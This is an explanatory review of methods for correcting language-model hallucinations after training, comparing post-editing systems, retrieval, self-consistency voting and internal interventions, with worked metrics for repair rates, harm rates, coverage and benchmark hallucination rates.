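# Correcting language model hallucinations from outside: post-editing, repeated sampling and hinting compared with internal interventions

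## What hallucinations are and where they can be corrected

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by how likely it is to come next. The result is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that the model's given source does not support. Examples are a wrong date for a treaty, or a summary that gives a cause for an event when the source document mentions none. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a wider definition that also covers text that contradicts itself. In practice, a contradiction matters mostly because it shows that at least one of the statements is false.

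Two kinds of remedy for hallucinations work on a model that has already been trained. External mitigation acts only on prompts and outputs. It includes post-editing (checking a finished text and rewriting the parts that look wrong or unsupported), self-consistency (sampling several answers and returning the most frequent) and progressive hinting (asking again with the model's earlier answers as hints, until the answer stops changing). Internal intervention changes the network's internal values while it generates text.

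Researchers first developed self-consistency and progressive hinting for arithmetic and reasoning problems. A model solves a word problem in steps, and a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the next. Recalling a person's date of birth involves no such steps, so a model that has learned the wrong date may well give it every time. Gains on school mathematics are therefore weak evidence that either method corrects false factual claims, and both methods need separate tests on factual questions.

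### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with the source the user supplied. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes the two with a passage that names the former holder of an office. Suppose, using invented names, that an old passage gives Brandt as director of an institute, but Weil has since taken over. If a user pastes in the passage and asks who directs the institute today, the answer "Brandt" is faithful to the passage but factually wrong.

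The answer "Brandt" is faithful to the passage but false, while "Weil" is true but unsupported by the passage. "Olsen" would be neither true nor supported. If the user asks who directs the institute according to the document, "Brandt" becomes the right answer and "Weil" becomes a mistake, because the question has changed even though the passage and the facts have not.

"Weil" is thus a hallucination if the task is to summarise the document, and "Brandt" is one if the task is to give current information. A method that makes a model stick more closely to its passage can therefore raise faithfulness and lower factuality on the same question. A reported reduction in hallucination means little unless the reader knows which of these the experimenters scored.

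### Why the errors are there to correct

Cleaner training data would help, but it would not be enough to eliminate hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) proves that the statistical objective of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, leads to a model that generates errors even when the training data contain none. The proof relates generating a valid answer to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Generating is in some sense harder, because a generator implicitly has to judge each answer it might write. Where validity is hard to tell from the training examples, the model therefore generates errors.

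The proof has to allow for two kinds of model that make no errors: one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that recites an error-free corpus from memory. Neither is much use. When a method yields very few false statements, the reason may be that the model often declines to answer.

Lamba and colleagues use "prevention" only for changes to data and training, and "mitigation" only for repairs to existing output. Post-editing is therefore mitigation. Editing the network's internal values fits neither term well, because it happens after training but before any output exists.

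### How a model produces an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs its network once over the text so far, which is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text. The model then uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.

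The program around the network then turns scores into probabilities. With $z_w$ for the score of token $w$ and $T$ for a setting called temperature, the probability of $w$ is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}.$$

Suppose only three names are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top name's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. Sampling means drawing a token at random with these probabilities. Greedy decoding, also written as temperature 0, means always taking the token with the highest score. Voting over several answers needs a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would give the same answer each time, apart from small numerical differences.

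After the program picks a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the network again, so one early mistake can spoil a whole paragraph. If the model writes "Olsen" in the first sentence, every later forward pass takes "Olsen" as input, and the most likely continuations are facts that fit Olsen. Huang points out that adjusting the continuation after the name may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Going back to before the name, or fetching a new passage, can change which person the model writes about.

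### Five places for a correction

Huang's review sorts methods by the thing they alter on the way to an answer. There are five such places.

| Place | What the method changes | Access it needs | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the prompt | The text the model reads before it writes | Text in and out | Retrieved passages can be stale or misleading |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network during a forward pass | The running network itself | The edit depends on the calibration examples and on where one applies it |
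| Token scores | The scores just before the program picks a token | Scores, sometimes readouts from inner layers | Closer agreement with a passage need not mean more truth |
| Finished text | Claims in a completed draft | Text in and out | A model that checks itself has only its own knowledge to check with |
| Decision to answer | Whether to answer, and how much to assert | Text in and out, often several samples | Control of the error rate depends on the calibration setting |

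A method's row depends on where its correction takes effect, regardless of what other components it uses. A system that searches for a passage, drafts an answer and then checks the draft belongs in two rows.

The places also differ in the information they can add. Search can supply a fact the model lacks. Rereading a passage already in the prompt can reveal that the model missed its date. Several samples from one model can expose disagreement, although, as Huang puts it, agreement alone "supplies no independent witness". An edit to activations or token scores adds no new document, so it can help only if the needed fact is already in the prompt or the model's memory. Whether the fact is there is a separate question from how to retrieve it.

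Of the 116 works in the review, Huang assigns 48 to activations (29 of them from 2026), 23 to token scores, 11 to evidence in the prompt, 5 to revision of finished text (the latest from 2024) and 3 to the decision to answer. The other 26 are benchmarks, surveys and foundational works. Huang chose to emphasise activation steering, the practice of pushing activations in a chosen direction, so the counts don't measure which approach works. They do mean that the review is a better guide to internal methods than to post-editing.

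"Training-free" also covers methods that need calibration examples, for instance to set a threshold or estimate a direction. Of the review's 44 core methods, 12 need such examples and 32 use existing components as they are. None of the seven core methods that add evidence to the prompt needs calibration, but six of the 16 that edit internal states do. Huang leaves some well-known methods for editing internal states out of the core because they fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from the activations.

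### Where the external methods end

Changing the prompt is an external method, even though it also changes the activations the network computes from that prompt. The network still computes every activation by the rules it learned in training, whereas an internal intervention overwrites some activations partway through the computation or adds something to them.

For users, external and internal corrections differ mostly in the access they require. Anyone who can send text to a commercial model and read its reply can add evidence, take several samples, rewrite a draft or ask the model to decline when unsure. Editing activations requires control of the running network, which in practice means using a model with published weights or working at the company that owns the model.

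Retrieval before writing is external because it only adds text to the prompt, but, like an internal intervention, it acts before the answer exists and can influence every token. Huang cites FreshPrompt, a method that arranges search results in the prompt. On a test of 500 questions, many of them about changing facts, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's older model GPT-4 by 47.0 percentage points under strict marking, which checks every assertion in the answer. Under relaxed marking, which credits a correct main answer as long as the other details do not contradict it, the gain was 31.4 points. Adding more search results had diminishing returns. Going from one retained result to five added 9.2 points of strict accuracy, and going from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

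Retrieval can still fail: the search may miss the right passage, the system may rely on the wrong source, or the model may fail to use the passage it was given. In the example of the institute's director, a page about Brandt is on topic but out of date. If that page ranks first, relying more heavily on the first search result makes an error more likely. Labelling each passage with its source has a small and uneven measured benefit. In one comparison that Huang reports, labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one question set, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall.

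Score adjustment during decoding comes at the border from the other direction. Context-aware decoding, for example, runs the model with the passage and again without it, and favours tokens that the passage made more likely. In the general form that Huang gives, with $p_+$ for the probability in the preferred run, $p_-$ for the probability in the comparison run, and $a$ and $b$ as weights, the new score of a token is

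$$s(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w).$$

In the outdated passage example, suppose the model gives "Brandt" 60% and "Weil" 30% with the passage in the prompt, and 10% and 50% without it. These numbers are made up. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the method raises the odds in favour of "Brandt" from 2 to 1 to 20 to 1. As intended, the answer is now much more faithful to the passage, but because the passage is outdated, the answer is also much more likely to be false.

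This procedure does not overwrite any activations, so it is external by the strict definition, but it needs token scores, which a plain text interface does not supply. Some related methods also need access to the model's internals. DoLa compares scores from the last layer with scores computed from an earlier one, so it reads activations without changing them. DeCoRe runs a comparison pass in which it disables certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Huang still classifies DeCoRe as a token-score method, because the altered pass serves only as a reference and the comparison of scores picks the token. That classification seems right, though a user with only text access can run neither method.

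### Measuring a correction

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Coverage is the share that it answers at all instead of declining. Writing $A$ for the event that the system answers and $E$ for the event that it makes an error, Huang's definitions are

$$C = \Pr(A), \qquad R_{\text{sel}} = \Pr(E \mid A), \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = \Pr(E \cap A) = C\,R_{\text{sel}}.$$

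$C$ is coverage, $R_{\text{sel}}$ is the error rate among answered questions, and $R_{\text{joint}}$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. If every answer is either right or wrong, accuracy equals $C(1 - R_{\text{sel}})$.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. Coverage is 80%, the error rate among answered questions is 25%, errors per question asked are 20%, and accuracy is 60%. Discarding a quarter of its answers at random leaves, on average, 45 right and 15 wrong. Errors per question asked fall from 20% to 15%, an apparent improvement even though random removal does nothing to identify wrong answers. The error rate among answered questions is still 25%, and accuracy has fallen to 45%. Evaluations of a method that sometimes declines to answer therefore have to report coverage alongside the error rate.

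For methods that change answers, the useful comparison is question by question, before and after. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Wrong after | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | $n_{00}$ | $n_{01}$ |
| **Right before** | $n_{10}$ | $n_{11}$ |

The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the method makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. With $N$ questions in all,

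$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}, \qquad \text{harm rate} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_{01}-n_{10}}{N}.$$

Huang proposes these counts for a future test of activation edits, but they suit any correction method, including rewriting an answer or voting among several samples. They are useful because methods with the same net gain can behave very differently. Suppose a model initially answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One editor repairs 60 of the 400 wrong answers and spoils 10 of the right ones, while a second repairs 160 and spoils 110. Both raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the first has a repair rate of 15% and a harm rate of under 2%, while the second has a repair rate of 40% and a harm rate of 18%.

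The difference starts to bite when the underlying model improves. If the starting accuracy is 90% and both editors keep their rates, the cautious one now changes nothing on balance, and the bold one costs 12.5 points. A stronger model offers fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. A correction that helped an older model can thus hurt a newer one without any change in how it works. (The rates would probably shift too, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

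The four counts have no category for declined answers, and they score each answer as a whole. Long texts need to be scored claim by claim, because an answer may name the right director but invent the date of appointment. Strict and relaxed marking can give different results for such an answer. If a method deletes every difficult claim from a biography, a larger share of the remaining claims is supported, but the reader learns less. Experiments on long answers therefore need to report both the number of correct claims that remain and the share of claims that are correct.

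### How often current models guess

The most recent figures on the problem come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual recall run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scores declining to answer above a wrong guess. According to the firm's methodology, models get one attempt at each of 3,000 open questions and cannot use tools. The questions come without a passage, so the results measure factuality from memory, not faithfulness to a document.

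The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" whose name invites misreading. It is not the share of answers that are false. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or admitted it could not answer. In the earlier example, the model got 60 questions right, got 20 wrong and declined 20, so its rate would be 50%.

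On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Ignorance does not explain the high figures, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models on accuracy in the same test and still guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

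The rates give a fairer picture of what a user would see when they are read alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42% and amounts to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so its accuracy must have been about 65%, with about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly one in five of Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's, but Opus 5.5 also gave about seven more correct answers per 100 questions. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one.

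The hallucination rate alone can also make a model look better than it is. If the model in the example discards a quarter of its answers at random, its rate drops from 50% to 27%. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, but its accuracy was 48%, ten points below Carbon's.

The way developers and testers score models may partly explain all this guessing. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers gives models and the labs that train them an incentive to attempt every question. The tendency to guess can change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 88% for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro, while Google's later models are at 4% and 11%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy or that were public, added new ones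 and revised faulty ones. But most models score lower on the new set, so the change of questions probably does not explain so large a fall. On the revised set, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

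## Checking the finished text against evidence and rewriting it

Post-editing needs only the finished text, so the same editor can be used with different models, including those whose weights are secret. With outside evidence, it can also add facts that the model never learned. Chain-of-Verification, which has a model question its own draft, cannot add such facts unless it is connected to a search engine.

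Retrieval before writing also brings in new facts, but *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that models with documents in the prompt sometimes add outside material, ignore the documents or contradict them. A check after writing can catch these departures if the checker reads the documents more accurately than the writer did.

### Replacing names from a knowledge graph

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) repaired chatbot replies with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl). They first had people read 1,500 replies from a chatbot built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Between 21% and 40% of the replies contained a hallucination, depending on how the program picked tokens, and greedy decoding had the lowest rate. Most of the errors introduced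 something the graph did not support, typically a wrong name, so the method repairs only names.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the chatbot also credited him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. Correcting this error takes five steps.

1. A critic, which is a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, labels each word of the reply as hallucinated or sound. Here it flags the two titles.
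2. The program masks the flagged names. A second model, trained to fill gaps in text, reads the conversation, the relevant triples and the reply with its blanks, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each blank.
3. GPT-2 combines that vector with the vector of the name chosen for the previous blank, and outputs a query $q$, which plays the part of the missing relation.
4. The program scores every entity $o$ in the part of the graph near the topic $c$, here Roald Dahl, with $s = \sum_j c_j q_j o_j$.
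5. The entity with the highest score fills the blank. The repaired reply credits Dahl with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

No examples of hallucinated replies existed for training the critic, so the researchers made some by altering good replies. They replaced names with others of the same type from outside the local graph, or swapped subject and object, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". On 500 real GPT-2 replies that people had annotated, 83% of the critic's flags were right (its precision). It flagged 61% of the hallucinations (its recall), so the other 39% never reach the repair steps.

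A contrastive loss trains the search. For a correct triple $t$ and $n$ triples $t'_j$ with a wrong entity in them, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log s(t) + \log\Big(s(t) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(t'_j)\Big),$$

which falls as the right entity's score rises relative to the wrong ones. (The published formula has a minus sign before the second logarithm, apparently a misprint, since it would reward high scores for wrong entities too.) The loss matters a great deal. On reference replies, the top-scoring entity was the right one 73% of the time with it and 2% without it. The choice of wrong entities matters as well: when they came from other conversations in the training batch instead of the same neighbourhood of the graph, the figure was 42%.

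The main automatic measure was FeQA, which tests faithfulness by generating questions from a reply and checking whether the conversation and the graph give the same answers. For GPT2-KG, the simplest of the three chatbots tested, editing raised the score from 26.54 to 28.98. Replies written by people scored 33.34, so editing closed about a third of the gap. The headline gain of 20.35% is the mean of the three chatbots' relative gains, which were about 9% for GPT2-KG and about 18% and 34% for the other two.

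Masking every name, flagged or not, lowered GPT2-KG's score to 18.23, well below the score for the unedited replies. This is probably because a search that picks the wrong entity about a quarter of the time will replace many correct names with wrong ones. Replacement therefore helps only if the critic leaves most of the correct text unflagged.

People also rated 200 replies per chatbot that the critic had flagged, before and after editing. For GPT2-KG, the share with a hallucination fell from 97.5% to 56.5%, a repair rate of roughly 42%, and the fluency rating fell from 92.5 to 88.5. If the critic finds about 61% of hallucinations, the whole system repairs perhaps a quarter of all hallucinations. Nearly all of the rated replies contained hallucinations before editing, so the ratings give almost no information about the harm rate.

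### Searching the web and making small edits

Neural Path Hunter depends on a graph that covers the conversation, and most questions don't have one. RARR, a system by Gao and colleagues, replaces the graph with web search, and it replaces the specially trained parts with prompts to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters.

In the research stage, PaLM reads the draft and writes questions that cover its claims. The program samples three sets of questions and pools them. It sends each question to Google Search, cuts the top five pages into passages of four sentences, and keeps the passage that a relevance model ranks highest.

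The revision stage processes the pairs of question and passage one at a time. PaLM writes out what the draft and the passage each imply about the question, then classifies them as agreeing or disagreeing. The draft stays the same unless they disagree, in which case another prompt has PaLM identify the incorrect words and rewrite them. In one worked example in the prompt, the draft gives 45 minutes as the time a sleeper's nose takes to switch between nostrils, the passage gives about two hours, and the edit changes only the number. The program discards very large edits.

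Gao and colleagues score the result on two measures. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. With $y$ for the edited text, $A$ for a report of at most five passages, and $\text{AIS}(s, A)$ equal to 1 if a human judge would accept "according to $A$, $s$" and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A).$$

Preservation measures how much of the original draft $x$ survives:

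$$\text{Pres}(x,y) = \text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}(x,y)\cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\, 0\right).$$

$\text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}$ is 1 if a judge finds the original intent fully intact and 0 otherwise, and $\text{Lev}$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The preservation measure is necessary because an editor could otherwise reach 100% attribution by replacing the draft with any page from the search results.

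Attribution means that the text is faithful to the sources the search found. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" because a source that supports a claim can itself be wrong.

### Attribution against preservation

The comparison system was EFEC, an editor that Thorne and Vlachos trained on Wikipedia passages. Both editors revised the same drafts with the same evidence, so the differences in their results come from the editing.

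| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before and after | Original intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions (Natural Questions) | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% |
| | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning (StrategyQA) | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% |
| | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a dialogue (QReCC) | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% |
| | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

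EFEC improves attribution more than RARR in every test, gaining 12.9 points against RARR's 8.0 on the factual questions. But it often does so by dropping sentences. One draft gave the name of the head of an Indian pay commission, the year the government created the commission, and the wrong year for its report. EFEC reduced this to a single sentence with the year of creation, which was fully supported but left out the name and the year of the report. RARR corrected the report year from 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged. EFEC probably drops sentences because its training examples were single sentences.

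RARR preserves most of the original text, but more than half of the sentences in the factual answers still lacked full support after its edits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of those claims need no source, but others are hallucinations that remain in the supposedly checked text.

Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the drafts by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and the edited versions still scored 88% on preservation. So most of the conflict between the two measures comes from weak searching and editing rather than from the drafts themselves.

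RARR also made no edit in 90% of cases where the evidence already supported nearly everything in a factual answer. The agreement check is part of the reason. When the researchers removed it and had PaLM revise the draft after every passage, preservation on these answers fell from 89.6% to 82.6% and an automatic attribution score fell from 54.9 to 50.6. In one such edit, PaLM wrote that ballast water had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, based on a passage that described how ships' ballast water spreads invasive species but did not mention that starfish.

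The check does not stop every bad edit. One draft correctly said that a police drama first aired on NBC, but RARR changed this to MeTV because it found a page inviting people to watch repeats there. In a chain of reasoning about whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, it corrected the number of fingers on each hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough, so the edited text contradicts itself. When PaLM extracted short answers from the edited texts, accuracy rose by roughly 5% on the factual questions, but on the reasoning questions it fell for every editor in the comparison, by up to 2.6%.

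### Training editors on planted errors

RARR calls a very large model many times per draft, which Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) report in *PURR* takes about 40 seconds per statement. They trained a much smaller editor that takes about two seconds. To get training examples, they searched the web for each of some 6,000 questions and had GPT-3.5 summarise the best passages into a clean statement. They then prompted GPT-3.5 to add errors to the statement. In one example, the new head coach of an American football team became the assistant coach, and his 23 years of experience became 19. The editor learned to restore the clean statement from the altered one and the passages. If a statement had too few good passages, the researchers added irrelevant ones to teach the editor to ignore them. The training set cost about $250.

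On the factual questions, PURR raised the automatic attribution score from 44.8 to 59.8, while RARR raised it from 44.7 to 53.8. PURR also changed slightly less of the text. Because PURR is a small editor, this supports the view that the conflict between improving attribution and preserving the original text depends largely on the editor's skill. PURR still made errors when given distracting evidence. After receiving passages about an early attempt to catch a killer whale, it changed the whale's location from an aquarium in Seattle to the marine park whose crew had been chasing it.

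FAVA extends the approach beyond wrong names and numbers. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), Mishra, Asai and colleagues had students annotate about 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors. The others were wrong relations, sentences false as a whole, invented things, opinions stated as facts, and claims that nobody could verify. An editor like Neural Path Hunter would miss these other types, which were about half of all the errors. To train FAVA, the researchers had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert all six types of error into text, producing 35,074 training passages. FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, learned from these to mark each error by type and replace or delete it.

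FActScore measures the share of individual claims in a text that a reference source supports. On biographies, editing with FAVA raised the score from 66.7 to 70.0 for drafts by ChatGPT and from 42.5 to 51.8 for drafts by the weaker Alpaca 13B. When ChatGPT was instead prompted to edit its own drafts, their score fell from 66.7 to 58.6 without evidence and to 62.7 with five retrieved documents. ChatGPT tended to see contradictions and opinions where there were none. A fluent model with a search engine is therefore not automatically a good editor.

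FAVA's gain in FActScore does not show how many claims the editor corrected and how many it merely deleted, because FActScore measures only the share of claims that are supported. FAVA is also weak on invented entities, which are the hardest to check. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 16.7 for invented entities in ChatGPT's answers, compared with 54.5 for wrong ones. A single page can refute a birth date, but showing that a book does not exist takes a wide search, and FAVA reads only five documents.

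Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports a best word-level F1 of 52% on errors planted by replacing words, but GPT-5.4 scored only 16.9% on 147 real errors from published corrections. People made those real errors, and a language model's own errors may look more like planted ones, since language models produced many of the planted errors. Neural Path Hunter's critic, trained only on artificial errors, still did tolerably well on real GPT-2 replies. Even so, a score on planted errors probably overstates how well an editor will perform in use.

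### Finding the right evidence

The main problem may be finding the right evidence rather than editing the text. Chen and colleagues examined 20 texts that still had little support after PURR had edited them. In seven cases the questions had missed the relevant claim, in nine the search had not found the best evidence, and in one the error came from the editor. The remaining three had other causes, such as a statement too vague to check. The sample is small, but better evidence also improved FAVA's results with no change to its editor. The score for Alpaca 13B rose from 42.5 to 44.2 with one retrieved document, to 47.0 with five, and to 50.1 when the documents included the opening of the article about the person in question.

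*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on the search. Its system, FIDES, splits an answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, because a search for "it is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" will not find Mount Rainier. It then splits each sentence into single facts, uses each fact as a query, and revises the answer where evidence conflicts with it, much as RARR does.

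On factual answers from GPT-3.5, the evidence that FIDES found gave a support score of 0.665 before editing and 0.681 after it. RARR's score rose from 0.508 to 0.556. FIDES already scored clearly higher than RARR before any editing, and on another set of questions its edits left the score almost unchanged (0.801 before, 0.799 after). Much of what this literature counts as improvement is therefore better documentation of claims already in the draft, which helps readers check those claims but does not reduce the number of false statements.

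Using the draft's own statements as queries also risks finding only sources that support them. Gao and colleagues describe a draft containing the claim that California grows more peaches than Georgia or any other state. A search with the full sentence found an article that supported the claim. A search with the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article with the information that South Carolina had overtaken California. The first search leads to a higher score because the draft can stay as it is, but neither score settles which article is right. FIDES searches with statements, so it may be more prone to this problem.

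The choice of source also determines what kind of error an editor corrects. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) applied RARR and Chain-of-Verification to summaries, using the model's memory, the original article, or a search engine as the source. Checking against the article improves faithfulness, whereas checking against the web is meant to improve factuality and may change a summary that reported its article accurately. An editor that searches through only one channel also inherits that channel's biases and gaps, a weakness that *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) finds in many existing systems.

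### HalluClean and editing with little evidence

*Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) keeps the basic plan of Neural Path Hunter. It masks the uncertain parts of a claim in several ways and has a language model fill the blanks. The prompt includes similar sentences from a reference collection.

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), by contrast, uses no outside evidence by default. A model plans how to check a text, carries out the plan step by step, classifies the text as hallucinated or not, and if necessary rewrites it using its analysis. With GPT-3.5 as the model, this removed 72.5% of the hallucinations in a set of answers to questions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but only 25.5% of the hallucinated answers ended up close to the reference answer. For summaries, where the source document is part of the input, the two figures were 59.5% and 59.0%.

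The gap in question answering suggests that the model can often remove a false claim even when it can't supply the true one. The closeness score compares wording, so some correct answers may fail because they are phrased differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole 47-point difference. A user looking for a fact may instead get a vaguer answer or a different wrong one.

Zhao and Zhang also tested the checking step with background knowledge from the benchmark in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 82.3%, and F1 from 67.8% to 80.4%. If half of the test answers were hallucinated, which the other reported figures fit, these scores imply something more specific. Without the background, the checker caught about 70% of the bad answers and also flagged about 37% of the good ones. With it, it caught about 73% and flagged about 8% of the good ones. Evidence hardly helped the model find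 errors. Its main benefit was to clear correct answers of suspicion, and an editor that rewrites everything it flags needs exactly that to keep its harm rate down. (The benchmark supplied the right background, so this test leaves out failures of search.)

### An audit of every flag

Most evaluations of post-editors use another model to decide what counts as an error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) judged errors by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that failed, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each question three times with each of four search set-ups, for a total of 1,920 runs. They examined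 all 606 flags from the first round, and a practising physician confirmed every error they counted as genuine.

Only 284 of the flags, or 47%, marked a genuine error. In 235 cases the guideline supported the claim and the checker was wrong to flag it. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline. The best search set-up, which was limited to the relevant section of the relevant guideline, raised the share of flags that marked genuine errors to 50.6%.

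Many flags concerned the same claim in different runs. They covered 59 distinct errors and 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had misjudged. The rewriting treated them as follows.

| Outcome after rewriting | Genuine errors (59) | Correct claims flagged by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened until it passed | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
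| Claim kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The system repaired 38 errors and turned 15 correct claims into errors. It also lost content, weakening 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were right according to another source. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues attribute the damage to the checker, because an editor told to fix a correct claim can hardly do anything useful.

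Counted claim for claim, the system reduces hallucinated content about sixfold, from 284 claims to 49. The reported reduction of roughly tenfold compares 284 claims with 32 answers. More importantly, these counts and the reported rate of genuine errors, 1.7% of final answers, leave out errors that the checker never flagged. In a blind review of 100 claims that had passed, the physician's verdicts implied an error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that rate gives about 450 errors, more than the checker had caught. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the finding that a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors.

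Needless editing also happens outside medicine. *CLFEC* (2026) measured it on Chinese professional writing, where editors had to correct both language and facts. A retrieval-based editor using DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.094 edits per 100 characters on paragraphs with no errors, more than the 0.72 needed on paragraphs with a mixture of errors. When the model worked as an agent, the rate on error-free paragraphs fell to 0.391, which is still high.

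A better checker would help. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine errors in the heart study but only 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. Acting only on flags that both models support would raise the share of genuine errors from 47% to 61%, but would let 50 of them through. Repeated runs can catch errors that a single run misses. Three runs together found 71% to 80% of the known errors, and each run cost less than two cents. But acting on every flag from every run also means acting on all the mistaken ones. When Masimov and colleagues required at least three of the four search set-ups to flag a claim, they found 64.4% of the known errors, but about half of the flags were still wrong.

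## Sampling several answers and keeping what they agree on

Running the medical checker several times exposed errors that a single run missed. Repetition can also help without a guideline or search engine to check against. If a user asks a model the same question ten times at a temperature above zero, the answers often differ. Most questions have many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so guesses tend to vary more than answers the model has learned. The most frequent answer should therefore be right more often than a single sample. The method needs no training or labels.

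### Counting votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for questions with short answers. Their prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The program draws $m$ outputs, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, ignores the reasoning, and returns the answer with the most votes:

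$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, the model behind RARR, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The baseline was a single greedy answer with the same prompt. A version of GPT-3 improved from 60.1% to 78.0%. These models are long outdated, so the figures don't reflect current performance. The weakest model in the study, with 20 billion parameters, gained much less, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting helps little when the right answer rarely appears among the samples.

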